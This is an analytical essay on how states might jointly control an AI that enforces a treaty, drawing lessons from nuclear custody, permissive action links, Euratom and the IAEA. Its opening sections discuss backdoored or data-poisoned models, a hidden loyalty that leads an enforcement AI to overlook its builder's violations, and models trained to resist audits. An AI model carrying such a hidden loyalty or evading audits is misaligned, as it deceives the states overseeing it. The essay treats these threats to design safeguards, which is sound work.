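A reproducible training record would contain the data in the order it was used, the code, the random numbers and regular copies of the unfinished model. Another member could start from one of these copies, repeat the next stretch of training and check that the result matched the next copy. Souly and colleagues did something similar when they resumed training a published model with 6.9 billion parameters from its halfway point. They could do this because its developers had released the necessary files.

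Replaying the training run would be good protection against changes made after training. The backdoor from Choudhary and colleagues is undetectable only in the sense that a model containing it can't be told apart from one with random noise added to its weights. Members with a trustworthy record of the training could still ask why the delivered weights differed from the recorded ones at all. An exact match may be difficult to get, because large runs on many chips can produce slightly different rounding errors each time. Replaying short stretches would keep those differences small.

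The record cannot show that nobody tampered with the training data. If the original data contained 250 poisoned documents, a perfect replay of the training would reproduce the backdoor. But if the AI later overlooked a violation, the members could search the record for the cause, provided that several of them had kept copies.

### Separate audits and the risk of theft

Each member could also audit the finished model with its own staff and tools, so that none had to rely on the dominant member's conclusions. If nine independent audits each had a 35.5% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one succeeded. Real audits would do worse, because some behaviours are much easier to find than others. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator, using only conversation, identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts across four models, but found one model's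 opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Nine similar audits might all miss the same loyalty, so the members would do better to use different methods.

However, full access makes theft easier. If nine audit teams each had a copy of the weights, thieves would have nine targets, and a government with a copy could practise evading the AI. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a model's integrity (nobody has secretly altered it) from its confidentiality (nobody has stolen it). Wider access helps members check integrity but puts confidentiality at risk.

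The auditors could instead bring their tools to the model at a jointly guarded site, run them on sealed machines, and leave with a report but no weights. This would be slower, and some research would be difficult in a locked room. The host might also spy on the tools and train the next model to defeat them. *AuditBench* gives good reason to worry about this, since training models against known methods of questioning made them harder to audit. The machines would therefore have to protect the tools from the host as well as the weights from the auditors.

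I still expect most members to want this access, and they would be right to insist on it. The state that trains the AI has the best opportunity to keep a private copy. Denying the other members access would not remove any such copy, and would leave them unable to check a model that their most powerful partner might already know how to evade.

### Several models that must agree

The members could avoid relying on any one trainer by building several enforcement AIs. Suppose the United States, China and a group of other countries each supplied one. If the American AI were secretly loyal to the United States, the other two would not be affected.

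The effect of a hidden loyalty also depends on the voting rule. If all three models had to agree before the regime disabled a training run, each builder could protect its own runs by training its model never to vote against them. If two votes were enough, no builder could shield a violator or condemn an innocent country alone, but two allied builders could do both. One model should be enough to raise an alarm, because a false alarm would waste the inspectors' time, which is much less serious than shutting down a data centre.

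Unlike duplicate processors, honest AIs will often disagree. If only the Chinese model reported an American run, it might be biased, or it might be better at spotting that kind of disguise. People would have to examine the evidence, which takes time. Few countries could build a competitive model. New Zealand and the Netherlands would probably have to share one with larger partners, and a weaker model would miss more violations even if it had no hidden loyalty.

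Models built separately may also share a flaw, because they learn from much of the same public text. If, as Souly and colleagues found, roughly the same number of poisoned documents works on models of very different sizes, one state might plant documents on the web that affect every member's model. Developers sometimes train new models on the output of existing ones, which could spread a hidden trait further.

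Even a small chance of a shared flaw removes most of the benefit of extra models. If three models each miss a disguised run 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. Adding a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes all three miss the run raises that figure to about 5.1%, and a fourth model would barely reduce it.

Builders could lower this chance by using different data, avoiding one another's models and filtering public text separately. They would lose some useful data, and the models probably could not be made completely independent. The members should therefore also send human inspectors to a random selection of facilities that every model has cleared. These visits could catch a violation that all the models had missed, whether because of a hidden loyalty or an ordinary error.

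## What did shared control of nuclear weapons show about codes and custody?

In the late 1950s the United States began putting nuclear warheads on its allies' aircraft and missiles. It wanted the allies to be able to fire within minutes of an order from Washington, but not without one. This is probably the closest precedent for a powerful machine located in one country while another shares command of it. The main difference from an enforcement AI hosted by the dominant member state is that the countries hosting these weapons were nearly always the weaker partners.

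### American bombs on allied aircraft

NATO's heads of government approved the plan in December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The United States would supply the warheads and the soldiers to look after them. The allies would build the storage sites and guard them from outside. Warheads would pass to allied forces only once fighting began.

NATO's military headquarters defined American custody as enough control that nobody could take a weapon without permission except by an act of force. According to the formerly top-secret *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), nobody specified how much force that meant. The host country's troops guarded the weapons from outside the fence and were also the people best placed to seize one.

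With slower weapons, the Americans did keep real control. A crew could fit a warhead to an Honest John, a short-range rocket, only during an alert. Even then, an American custodian kept the arming plug, without which the warhead could not detonate, and would insert it only after checking that the order to fire was genuine. Some Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missiles had to stand ready with their warheads fitted, but the custodians kept the arming plug and the parts that ignited the motor, and controlled the firing console.

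Aircraft on alert were harder to control. By early 1960 NATO's supreme commander, the American general Lauris Norstad, had allowed some allied squadrons to keep two aircraft ready to go within 15 minutes, with complete American nuclear weapons aboard. The pilot, aircraft and runway were all allied, and an American custodian stood nearby.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, thought this broke the law. The Atomic Energy Act barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. The Act never used the word "custody", which the US government had adopted in 1957 and defined more loosely than possession. Officials had also assured Congress in 1958 that they would keep the nuclear parts separate from the aircraft and missiles.

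Even the Committee's leading members disagreed about when custody ended. Senator Clinton Anderson thought the United States lost exclusive custody as soon as its weapon was attached to an allied aircraft. Representative Chet Holifield accepted that a custodian beside a parked aircraft was almost as good as a soldier guarding a bunker, but thought custody ended when the aircraft took off. The State and Defense Departments argued that the president could lawfully let the aircraft take off if an attack was imminent.

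Holifield then led an inspection of 15 nuclear sites in eight countries. In his report, which reached the new Kennedy administration in early 1961, he accused both departments of failing to comply with the intent of the law. The Committee regarded American custody as "fictional". According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Kennedy also wondered whether the arrangements "actually conformed to law".

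The Committee had the better argument, because the United States had lost control of its bomb if the custodian could not stop an armed aircraft from leaving.

### Two keys

Britain received Thor missiles, and Italy and Turkey received Jupiters. Both types could reach the Soviet Union from Europe. The US Defense Department decided that removing a vital part from each warhead would make the missiles too slow to launch, so it used a dual-key system instead. An officer from the host country's missile unit held one key and an American custodian held the other. A launch required both keys, so either government could block it.

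The Defense Department accepted that this was joint control of the missile, but insisted that the American key gave the United States full possession of the warhead. Ramey, the Committee's staff director, replied in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the United States had at most joint custody. He complained that nobody had officially told the Committee about the two keys until it asked. According to the Pentagon's own history, American custody then "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

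Requiring two keys would stop a single reckless officer, but it would protect much less against a host government willing to take the second key by force, since its troops could easily outnumber the custodians.

### Turkey in 1960 and the Jupiters in 1962

This danger seemed real when the Turkish army overthrew its government in May 1960. Later that year, the Joint Committee's staff told State Department officials that coup leaders might seize poorly protected weapons. The staff also said that Norstad had twice almost ordered all the weapons out of Turkey (National Security Archive, 2019). Norstad denied this. He said his headquarters had only made a routine check of its evacuation plans, and that he had not known about the check at the time.

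Norstad knew what orders he had considered, but he also had a reason to make the arrangements sound safe. Either way, the emergency plan was to remove the weapons, which would have been difficult if whoever had taken over the country wanted to keep them.

The same worry returned in 1975, after Congress cut off military aid to Turkey over its invasion of Cyprus and Turkey began closing American bases. The two countries were still allies, but American officials were discussing how to retrieve their bombs without provoking a fight. At a White House meeting, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger suggested telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then getting the weapons out. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Turks had behaved responsibly, although a couple of them had "wandered into these areas", presumably the storage sites.

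The Cuban missile crisis exposed a different weakness. On 22 October 1962, a few hours before announcing the blockade of Cuba, Kennedy asked whether the Americans at the Jupiter bases in Turkey had new orders. He did not want them to fire without his personal permission, even if the Soviet Union attacked the bases in response to American action against Cuba. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* describes his exchange with Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official. The Joint Chiefs thought the existing orders were sufficient and that repeating them would weaken them. Nitze added that NATO's plans required immediate execution of the "EDP" after a Soviet nuclear attack, and when Kennedy asked what that was, Nitze explained that it meant nuclear war.

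Kennedy insisted on a new order. Within an hour General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told NATO's commander that nobody was to fire the Jupiter missiles in Turkey or Italy without the president's specific authorisation. If anyone tried, the American custodians were to destroy or disable them.

Requiring two keys could not have removed Kennedy's worry, because the American and Turkish officers might both have believed that a war had started. Members of an enforcement regime should expect a similar problem. If all the key holders rely on the same mistaken report, for example, requiring more of them to agree adds little protection.

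### What Kennedy's locks were meant to do

Holifield's report recommended permissive action links (PALs) for every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* notes that the Joint Committee claimed credit for the idea, but that Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation may have thought of it first, in 1957 or 1958.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the options in May 1962. His memo, attached to The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), lists four aims in order of technical difficulty:

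- stopping a mentally disturbed individual from using a weapon
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it

Wiesner thought existing precautions already partly met the first aim. He expected the available locks to improve those precautions and deter unauthorised use by troops. But he said no lock could fully achieve the last aim until engineers developed weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. The first PALs therefore offered only partial protection against a government that has possession of the system, which is the threat that matters most for an enforcement AI.

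After visiting the nuclear laboratories, Taylor (1962) reported in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* that Sandia had developed a simple combination lock for the Jupiter missiles, which would delay a capable intruder by two to four hours. Scientists at Livermore were working on a more advanced system that would also guard against an ally seizing a weapon, but it would take several years and could not be added to old weapons.

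Wiesner gave Kennedy five choices. The White House figures below are estimates made before the work began.

| Option | Weapons that would receive locks | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiters, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
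| 3 | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| 4 | Option 3, plus weapons for US forces committed to NATO, except those for US systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| 5 | Option 4, plus weapons for US forces in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the fifth option. It cost about eight times as much as the first, but it put locks on weapons for both American and allied troops. This protected against reckless Americans and probably made the locks less insulting to the allies. An enforcement regime could likewise put identical locks on every member's machines. Kennedy's arrangement was still far from equal, because the United States held all the codes.

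### How a PAL works

The details of how a permissive action link (PAL) works are secret, but Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, pieced together a likely design from public sources. A nuclear weapon needs a high-voltage current to set off its detonators, and a PAL probably controls switches on the path of that current. The correct code closes the switches. A tamper-resistant skin is supposed to stop anyone from bypassing the switches, which one weapons designer suggested would be very difficult.

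Bellovin thinks a good lock should not contain the secret needed to open it, so that an attacker who takes it apart cannot learn how to arm the weapon. He also says a lock must interrupt something the weapon cannot work without. A lock on an AI's user interface would not do this, because a stolen copy of the AI could run without the interface.

Recent PAL codes have six or twelve digits. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so a thief who could try one every ten seconds would find it within 116 days. PALs prevent this by permanently disabling the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If a lock allowed ten attempts, the thief's chance of guessing a six-digit code would be 1 in 100,000.

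A commander can also split a code between two officers. If each knows half of a twelve-digit code, one officer acting alone has a million possibilities left to try instead of a trillion. Under Shamir's scheme, an officer with one share would still face all trillion. But with only ten attempts, a million possibilities are enough to make guessing impractical.

Different groups of weapons can have different codes, so a president could release some weapons without unlocking the rest. According to Bellovin, air bases hold encrypted copies of the codes, and the president's order may contain the key for decrypting them. If so, the people at the bases would need only that order to unlock the weapons.

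American generals opposed PALs at first because they resented the suggestion that Washington could not trust them and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. They later accepted them, partly because locked weapons could be placed nearer the front line with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Members of an enforcement regime might likewise be more willing to spread its machines across several countries if a machine was useless to whoever seized it.

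### Delays, and the disputed code of zeros

Official documents conflict with the claim that the United States had finished installing PALs in Europe by September 1962. Wiesner did not expect even the cheapest option to be complete before June 1963. The National Security Council tried to speed up the work in March 1963 with its *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). A letter from the Department of Defense (1964), written that July, still listed devices required for 1964, 1965 and 1966. Bellovin adds that some weapons in Greece or Turkey apparently had no PALs in 1974, and that half of all PALs in 1981 were mechanical combination locks. It is sensible to expect delays in fitting secure enclosures to AI chips too, particularly chips already in use.

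A lock also gives no protection if the people it is meant to restrain have the code. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the codes. In an emergency, he wrote, the government could give them to the custodian beside the weapon, which would restore "the state of readiness and control that exists today". An inspector could then confirm that the lock worked without realising that the custodian knew the code.

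The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision about PALs until officials had considered a feasibility report. The missiles later received a launch code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force set this code to eight zeros for years because commanders feared that crews would not receive a secret code in time. Bellovin repeats the claim, but in 2014 the Air Force told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

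Blair had worked with the missiles, so his account deserves some weight, but so does a formal denial to Congress. The public evidence does not settle which is right. If Blair was right, officers who disliked a safeguard made it worthless while leaving it in place, and outsiders could not tell.

The Minuteman is a closer parallel than the weapons in Europe to an enforcement AI hosted by its dominant member, because one country held the missile, the lock and the code. Other members could not assume that the host was using a lock properly just because it had installed one. They would need to create some of the keys themselves and regularly test that the AI rejected commands issued without them.

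### Ukraine had the weapons but not the codes

Ukraine in the early 1990s is the closest test of what a state can do when it has the weapons but someone else has the codes. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and more than 40 heavy bombers. It also had several thousand smaller nuclear weapons, which went to Russia by May 1992.

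In December 1991 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed that the Russian president could order the use of the strategic weapons only with the consent of the other three countries' leaders. This gave each of the three a formal veto, but Moscow kept the codes and the system for sending launch orders, and Ukraine had no lock of its own to enforce its veto. Ukrainian troops might have prevented a launch from their territory by force, but their government could not order a launch.

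Ukraine then claimed administrative control of the bases and asked the officers there to swear loyalty to it. Its engineers were unusually well placed to get round the codes, because a factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built some of the missiles and a company in Kharkiv had designed guidance systems for them. But Ukraine did not make nuclear warheads and would have struggled to maintain them.

Estimates differ on how long Ukraine would have needed to gain use of the weapons. A common figure is 12 to 18 months, though some people familiar with Ukraine's missile industry thought it could be done sooner. Sceptics expected a dependable force to take years, because Ukraine would also have needed new targeting data, its own command system and a way to replace ageing warheads. The two groups were partly answering different questions, since making one weapon work is much easier than running a nuclear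 force. Ukraine never made a serious attempt, so nobody knows which estimate was right.

The codes only gave Russia and the United States time to persuade Ukraine to give up the weapons. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to transfer the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, other compensation and security assurances, and the last warheads left in 1996. Ukraine badly needed money and international recognition, and the two largest nuclear powers both wanted it to disarm. A lock that delayed the United States for a year would help the other members of an enforcement regime much less, unless they had something comparable to offer or withhold.

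### Who makes the lock?

The United States did not need its allies to trust PALs, because it owned the weapons, designed the locks and held the codes. Trust becomes necessary when a state has to put another country's lock on a system it depends on. American newspapers reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan but concluded that this would be illegal. They also reported that Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden kill switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. Pakistan accepted other American help with nuclear security and said it had developed code locks of its own.

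Pakistan's fear was reasonable whether or not anyone planned such a switch. A PAL has to be able to stop a weapon from working, so the weapon's owner would need to be sure that only the right people could trigger that function. That would be hard without studying the design closely, and the United States would not want to reveal a design that also protected its own weapons.

Bellovin reports that the United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. The Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people", and divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. An enforcement regime could similarly divide control among engineers from rival countries who watch one another, for as long as the host country let them stay.

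### When the stronger state is the host

Each of these arrangements gave the stronger state more control than the host, except where the stronger state was itself the host.

| Machine | Host | Main technical control | What the host could do without breaking the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor missiles | Britain | One British and one American key | Refuse to turn its key |
| American bombs for allied aircraft | Various NATO allies | American codes, once PALs were in place | Refuse to fly |
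| Soviet strategic weapons | Ukraine | Codes in Moscow | Obstruct a launch by force |
| Minuteman missiles | United States | American codes | Choose the code and decide who had it |
| A jointly governed enforcement AI | Possibly the dominant member | Keys held by several states | Cut off its power and communications |

The arrangement in the last row would reverse the usual purpose of a PAL, because the weaker members would be trying to lock a machine located in the stronger state. If they designed the lock themselves, the United States would have the same worry as Pakistan. Joint design and separate enclosures from rival suppliers could reduce that worry, but the United States would still have to let other countries build something it could not easily open.

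A PAL is also better suited to a nuclear weapon than a similar lock would be to an enforcement AI. A nuclear weapon can stay locked for decades and needs its code only when someone intends to use it. A working enforcement AI would hardly ever be locked, so a lock would do less to delay someone trying to capture it.

Theft is also worse with an AI than with a bomb, because a single theft of the AI's weights would be enough to make any number of copies. Someone who broke into one bomb would have only that bomb, and the next might have a different code. Because weights can be copied, a host that handed them back could not show that it had kept no copy, whereas Ukraine could show that it had given up its warheads by handing them over to be counted and dismantled.

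When a PAL permanently disables a stolen bomb after too many wrong codes, the owner loses one weapon and the thief gains nothing. The same limit on an enforcement AI could help a host that wanted to knock it out, because the host could enter wrong codes on purpose. The limit would be safe only with expiring chip licences or a working copy of the AI in another country.

Britain's experience with the United States is the most useful guide to how much control a dominant member might share. The United States accepted a British key for the Thor missiles but gave Britain none for the American bombers at British bases. According to the National Security Archive (2005), President Truman privately promised in 1950 to consult Britain before using nuclear weapons, then refused to put the promise in writing. In 1952 the two governments agreed that any use of the bases in an emergency would be a joint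 decision "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". That wording left the United States free to act alone if it thought there was no time to consult.

British governments asked for the promise again whenever either country changed its leader. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden asked in 1953, but President Eisenhower would confirm only the public agreement about the bases. A 1958 agreement set out how the two leaders would consult by telephone, but the United States still refused to give Britain a veto.

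The Thors were different partly because British crews operated them. The United States also gave up little by accepting the British key, since it had plenty of other nuclear weapons that it could use without asking. It might likewise accept foreign keys to an enforcement AI if it had a national system that could do much of the same work. The other members could then stop the shared AI from acting, but the United States could still use its own.

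## Did Euratom's ownership of nuclear material bind the states that held it?

In March 1957, nine months before NATO approved the American stockpile plan, six western European states agreed to give up legal ownership of their most sensitive nuclear material. Their treaty created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. The same six states shared 17 votes in the Economic Community's Council, and one of them, France, was already preparing to build nuclear weapons. Euratom relied on law rather than the locks and custodians that the United States used, so it is a good test of what legal ownership can do when someone else has custody.

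### What the Community owned

Article 86 of the treaty makes special fissile material "the property of the Community". The term covers plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233. National law decides who owns everything else, including power stations.

Article 87 returns most of an owner's usual rights to whoever holds the material. A state or company that has properly acquired it has an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the treaty's other rules, such as those on inspection. The Community's accounts list the material's value as a debt owed by the holder, who takes any gain or loss when the price changes. A power company can therefore burn the Community's fuel in its own reactor and keep the profits.

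The Community can claim custody only in narrow circumstances. The Commission, its executive, may require holders to deposit surplus fissile material in a store under its supervision, but must return the material as soon as they ask. If a regime owned every AI chip in the world on these terms, the chips would still be in their users' data centres.

### The powers behind the title

The treaty also set up a Supply Agency, supervised by the Commission, to give all users equal access to nuclear fuel. The Agency has the first option on any ore or nuclear material that a member state produces. Only the Agency may make supply contracts, whether the seller is inside or outside the Community. In a shortage, it divides the supply among users in proportion to their orders.

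The inspection rules are in the part of the treaty called *Provisions for the Encouragement of Progress in the Field of Nuclear Energy*. The Commission must satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its holder has declared. This requirement does not forbid weapons, because a holder may declare a military use.

Before an inspector's first visit to a country, the Commission must consult that country's government. After that, the inspector can return without further consultation and has access "at all times" to the relevant places, records and people. If anyone refuses access, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, who must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. No council of member states has to vote first, unlike in the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It.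 But Euratom has no police, so it depends on national authorities to enforce the inspectors' right of access.

The Commission can punish an operator with one of four sanctions:

- a warning
- the loss of financial or technical help
- up to four months under an outside administrator
- the withdrawal of some or all of its nuclear material

The Commission and the operator's government must choose the administrator together, and an appeal normally suspends any sanction until the Court rules. None of the four sanctions applies to a state. If a government breaks the rules, the Commission can set it a deadline. If it misses the deadline, the Commission or any other member state can take it straight to the Court.

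### France decides that the supply rules have lapsed

The treaty's drafters knew they were guessing about a new industry. Article 76 allowed the Council, where national ministers vote, to confirm the supply rules after seven years. If the Council didn't confirm them, it had to adopt new ones unanimously. The seven years ended on 31 December 1964. The Commission had proposed amendments a month earlier, but the ministers neither confirmed the old rules nor agreed on new ones.

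France took the view that the rules had lapsed. *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer* (Roemer, 1971), the independent legal adviser's advice to the Court, says the French government told French firms so in November 1965. The French Atomic Energy Commission, the state body that also developed France's nuclear weapons, then began trading without telling the Supply Agency. It imported 3,555 kg of slightly enriched uranium from West Germany, 116 kg of plutonium from Italy's state electricity company and more plutonium from Canada. It also supplied about 2,000 kg of enriched uranium to Italy's nuclear agency. Buyers and sellers in two other member states therefore took part in these deals, but the European Commission sued only France.

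Inspection reports revealed the deals in 1968. France had never claimed that the inspection rules had lapsed, so inspectors were still checking its civil stocks and could see material for which the Agency had no contract.

France had a plausible defence. The treaty's drafters had expected a shortage of uranium, but there was soon a surplus. Since 1960 the Agency had let users negotiate their own contracts for natural uranium, and it was deemed to have concluded a contract if it did not object within eight days. France said the Agency had never objected to one. For enriched uranium, the United States was almost the only supplier, so the Agency had little to balance. The Commission replied that joint buying strengthened Europe's position against the American monopoly, and that users still had to submit their contracts.

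In *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971), the European Court of Justice ruled against France. It held that the member states had given real powers to a Community of unlimited duration and could take them back only where the treaty expressly said so. The old supply rules therefore remained in force until the Council replaced them. The Court rejected legal uncertainty as an excuse, because France could have asked it to make the Council act. It also held that it did not matter whether France's conduct had harmed anyone. The Commission lost on one point because it had not shown that France's published mining reports left out anything it needed.

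*Permanence of Powers*, an article by Brush, a lawyer at the US Atomic Energy Commission, treated the judgment as a step towards a federal constitution for Europe, since the Court had protected the powers of even a subsidiary body. That is a fair reading of the law, but in practice the Court only declared that France had broken the treaty and ordered it to pay the costs. It imposed no fine and left the uranium and plutonium where they were. By then, six years had passed since France told its firms to ignore the rules. It is unclear how soon French firms changed their practice.

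The same dispute could arise over a temporary treaty, such as Forethought's first agreement for "Intelsat for AGI". If that agreement expired before the members had settled on permanent rules, the United States could argue, as France did, that it was no longer bound by the old ones. The treaty should explicitly keep the old rules in force until new ones replace them. That would favour whichever members the old rules suited, but without it the strongest member could escape its obligations by prolonging the talks.

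### The Supply Agency and Russian fuel

The treaty still contains the supply rules and the seven-year clause. The Euratom Supply Agency describes its aim as security of supply, particularly of fuel for power stations. It also runs a forum that coordinates research reactor schedules so that hospitals don't run short of medical isotopes.

The Agency's most sensitive task now is to help EU countries stop buying nuclear fuel from Russia. World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*, which covers the Agency's report for 2025, puts Russia's share of uranium deliveries to the EU that year at 15.98%. By the end of the year, every EU operator of Russian-designed VVER reactors had a contract for fuel from another supplier. Enrichment has changed more slowly. According to S&P Global, Russia's share fell only from 23.6% to 22.6% in 2025, and the amount it delivered rose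 by about 12%.

The Euratom Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude contracts, so it could legally have refused to sign any with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but some reactors would then have had no fuel. The foreword to its *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025) credits utilities and other companies with the progress so far, and the Agency has worked largely by publishing figures and recommending actions to them. Its legal monopoly on buying gave it little power over a supplier that its members could not quickly replace. An AI regime with the sole right to buy advanced chips would depend on TSMC and ASML in much the same way.

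### When the Commission punished an operator

The Commission has imposed sanctions in at least four cases:

| Year | Operator | What went wrong | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), Lingen, West Germany | Flew about 147 kg of enriched uranium to the United States by mistake | Four months under outside administration |
| 1992 | UK Atomic Energy Authority, Dounreay | Did not record transfers of uranium or measure it properly | Warning |
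| 2006 | British Nuclear Group Sellafield | Kept inadequate accounts of nuclear material | Warning, repealed in 2009 |
| 2021 | National Nuclear Research Centre, Portugal | Had unreliable accounts and did not declare its installations correctly on time | Warning |

According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), the German case began when an employee left a pallet of uranium containers outside near some empty ones, where it was forgotten. Another employee saw the radiation labels on the uranium containers, assumed that they were empty too, relabelled them and loaded them onto a lorry. The containers were flown to Seattle, and ANF's American parent company discovered the uranium during a routine radiation check. ANF told the Commission the next day.

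The Commission accepted that this was an accident, but still imposed the longest period of administration that the treaty allows. The administrators could read any document and give any instruction to managers or staff, but only on safeguards matters. A second decision by the European Commission (1990) records that the West German government agreed in a letter of 15 August. The administrators' term ran from 21 August to 21 December, according to an order that the European Court of Justice made after ANF challenged the sanction.

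Remarkably, an international body was able to put its own appointees in charge of part of a private factory in one of its largest member states. But West Germany had nothing to hide and agreed to the choice of administrators. A government protecting a secret programme could have blocked the sanction by refusing to agree on anyone.

A warning does not need the government's consent, so the Commission could issue one against a large member's wishes, but there is little sign that it had to. Euratom's inspectors twice reported unrecorded transfers at Dounreay in 1991. A stocktaking that November then found far too large a gap between the uranium in the plant and the uranium in the books. The operator closed the plant and investigated, and the British energy department sent the results to Brussels. The gap shrank after a recount, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992*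 (1992) found no sign of diversion.

In its Sellafield decision (2006), the European Commission also did not find that material was missing. It later withdrew the decision, according to the Commission's Polish summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010). In the Portuguese case, *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021* (2021) gave the research centre three months to explain how it had corrected its accounts. The Commission did not take away nuclear material in any of the four cases, although that is the most severe sanction and the one closest to what an owner might do.

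### Plutonium that the inspectors could not count

The Commission did confront the British government over B30, a set of old storage ponds at Sellafield. Nuclear Engineering International's *Sellafield EC versus UK* puts the plutonium in the ponds at about 1.3 tonnes. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg may be enough for a bomb, so this plutonium, once separated from the spent fuel, could make more than 160 bombs. About 400 kg of it was in sludge on the pond floors. Inspectors had complained for years that the water was too murky and the radiation too strong for them to check the contents properly.

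In March 2004 the European Commission ordered Britain to produce a plan to correct this, according to its *Nuclear safeguards* (2004). The Commission found Britain's reply inadequate and decided that September to go to the Court, according to the Commission's *Nuclear safety at Sellafield* (2004). A British minister said in Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, that the government wanted to cooperate and was still waiting for the Commission to explain the basis of its case. More than a year later an Irish minister told the Oireachtas (2005), Ireland's parliament, that the dispute was continuing.

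Nobody appears to have accused Britain of diverting this plutonium, and the ponds really were difficult to inspect. But the plutonium belonged to the Community because Euratom's safeguards covered the ponds, and for years the Community could not establish how much it owned. Its inspectors needed clearer water and British help, and the Community's ownership did not secure either.

### What title would add to an enforcement regime

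Euratom's accounting was still fairly reliable. Its inspectors exposed the French deals and noticed the problems at Dounreay before the operator found them in its own stocktaking. They could do this because members let them in and generally accept the Court's rulings. Euratom shares its institutions with the European Union, so a member that defied the Court over plutonium would also endanger the legal system that protects its trade. A regime led by the United States and China would have no such court, and neither country would have as much to lose by ignoring one.

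Common ownership of the enforcement AI could still have some value. If the host kept a private copy of the model, the other members could call it theft without arguing about who had paid for the training. Courts and companies in other countries might then refuse to help the host use the copy. That would be awkward for a small country but probably bearable for the dominant member.

Euratom's methods would also suit chips better than model weights. Inspectors caught France because plutonium that arrives in a store must have a source, and uranium that leaves one creates a gap in the accounts. Chips are similar enough for stocktaking to be useful, but it would not reveal that someone had copied a model, because the original would still be there.

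### The exemption for defence

Article 84 exempts defence material from safeguards while it is being specially processed for military use and, after that, while it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. The Community owns only material that is subject to safeguards, so it does not own the exempt material. France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960, and Britain already had nuclear weapons when it joined in 1973. Euratom never owned or inspected the material in either country's warheads.

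The Court later read the exclusion broadly. Article 37 requires governments to give the Commission details of any plan for disposing of radioactive waste, and makes no exception for defence. Britain did not report its plans for dismantling a military reactor in London, and the Commission took Britain to court. The Court ruled that military installations fall outside the treaty altogether, according to the summary on InforMEA, a database of environmental law.

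The best defence of the exemption is that no common system would have existed without it. France would hardly have handed its weapons material to a body in which West Germany had a vote. With the exemption, it accepted the same inspections of its civil industry as its neighbours. Britain later did too, even at Dounreay, where civil and military installations shared a site. France would have built the bomb either way. Since Euratom's main purposes were to share out fuel and check declared uses, the exemption left most of its work intact.

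A similar exemption would be much more damaging for an enforcement AI. The regime would exist to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and such a model would be no safer in a defence ministry. A government could also exempt a forbidden project simply by putting the army in charge of the data centre, since military and civilian developers can use the same chips. The country with the most chips and the largest defence budget would benefit most.

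Some exemption is probably unavoidable, because no major power will let foreign inspectors examine its military AI systems. A narrower exemption might cover running existing models in declared military data centres but not training new ones. Inspectors could count the chips there and check their power use and network connections without seeing the models. States would still find this far more intrusive than anything France accepted in 1957.

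## Has the IAEA Board been able to act independently of its strongest members?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) exempts its strongest members too. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must let the agency inspect all their nuclear material. The treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty. Each has made a "voluntary offer" that lets the agency inspect civil sites the government chooses to list and can later remove.

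The IAEA's Board of Governors cannot find that the United States has a forbidden weapons programme, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the dominant members from its ban on nuclear weapons. The Board's record therefore can't show whether a dominant member would submit to enforcement. It is more useful as evidence of how such a member might use a shared institution unilaterally or gradually capture it through staff and information.

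### Thirty-five seats and no veto

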